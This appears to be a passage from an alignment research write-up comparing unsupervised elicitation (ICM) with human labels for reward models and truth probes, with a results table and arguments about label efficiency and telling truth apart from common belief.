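| Claude 4 Sonnet reward model | ICM on 5,000 pairs | 6% worse with 512 human labels, but better than ICM with 5,000 |
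| GSM8K and Alpaca, training | Little or no gain from using about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 | About 10 points better with 30,000 than with 2,000 |

The first two rows and the last come from Shrivastava and colleagues, and the third from Wen and colleagues. Human labels helped the reward model most on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time and most of the other reward models' accuracy was close to chance.

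Rejecting a misleading feature could take far fewer labels. Suppose one candidate set of answers is entirely correct and another repeats the professor's answers, which are right half the time. Seven random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the professor's errors. If the professor were right 95% of the time, it would take 90 random checks to have the same chance. But someone who can compare the two sets needs to check only one question on which they differ.

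Easy-to-hard training is seriously limited because its labelled questions must be ones that people can answer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods may fail where a prominent and consistent human belief is wrong. If most people get each easy question right, "what is true" and "what people believe" give the same labels, so adding more of these labels cannot determine which of the two a probe learns. Anchor facts would be more useful if they came from questions on which a common belief is known to be false, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.
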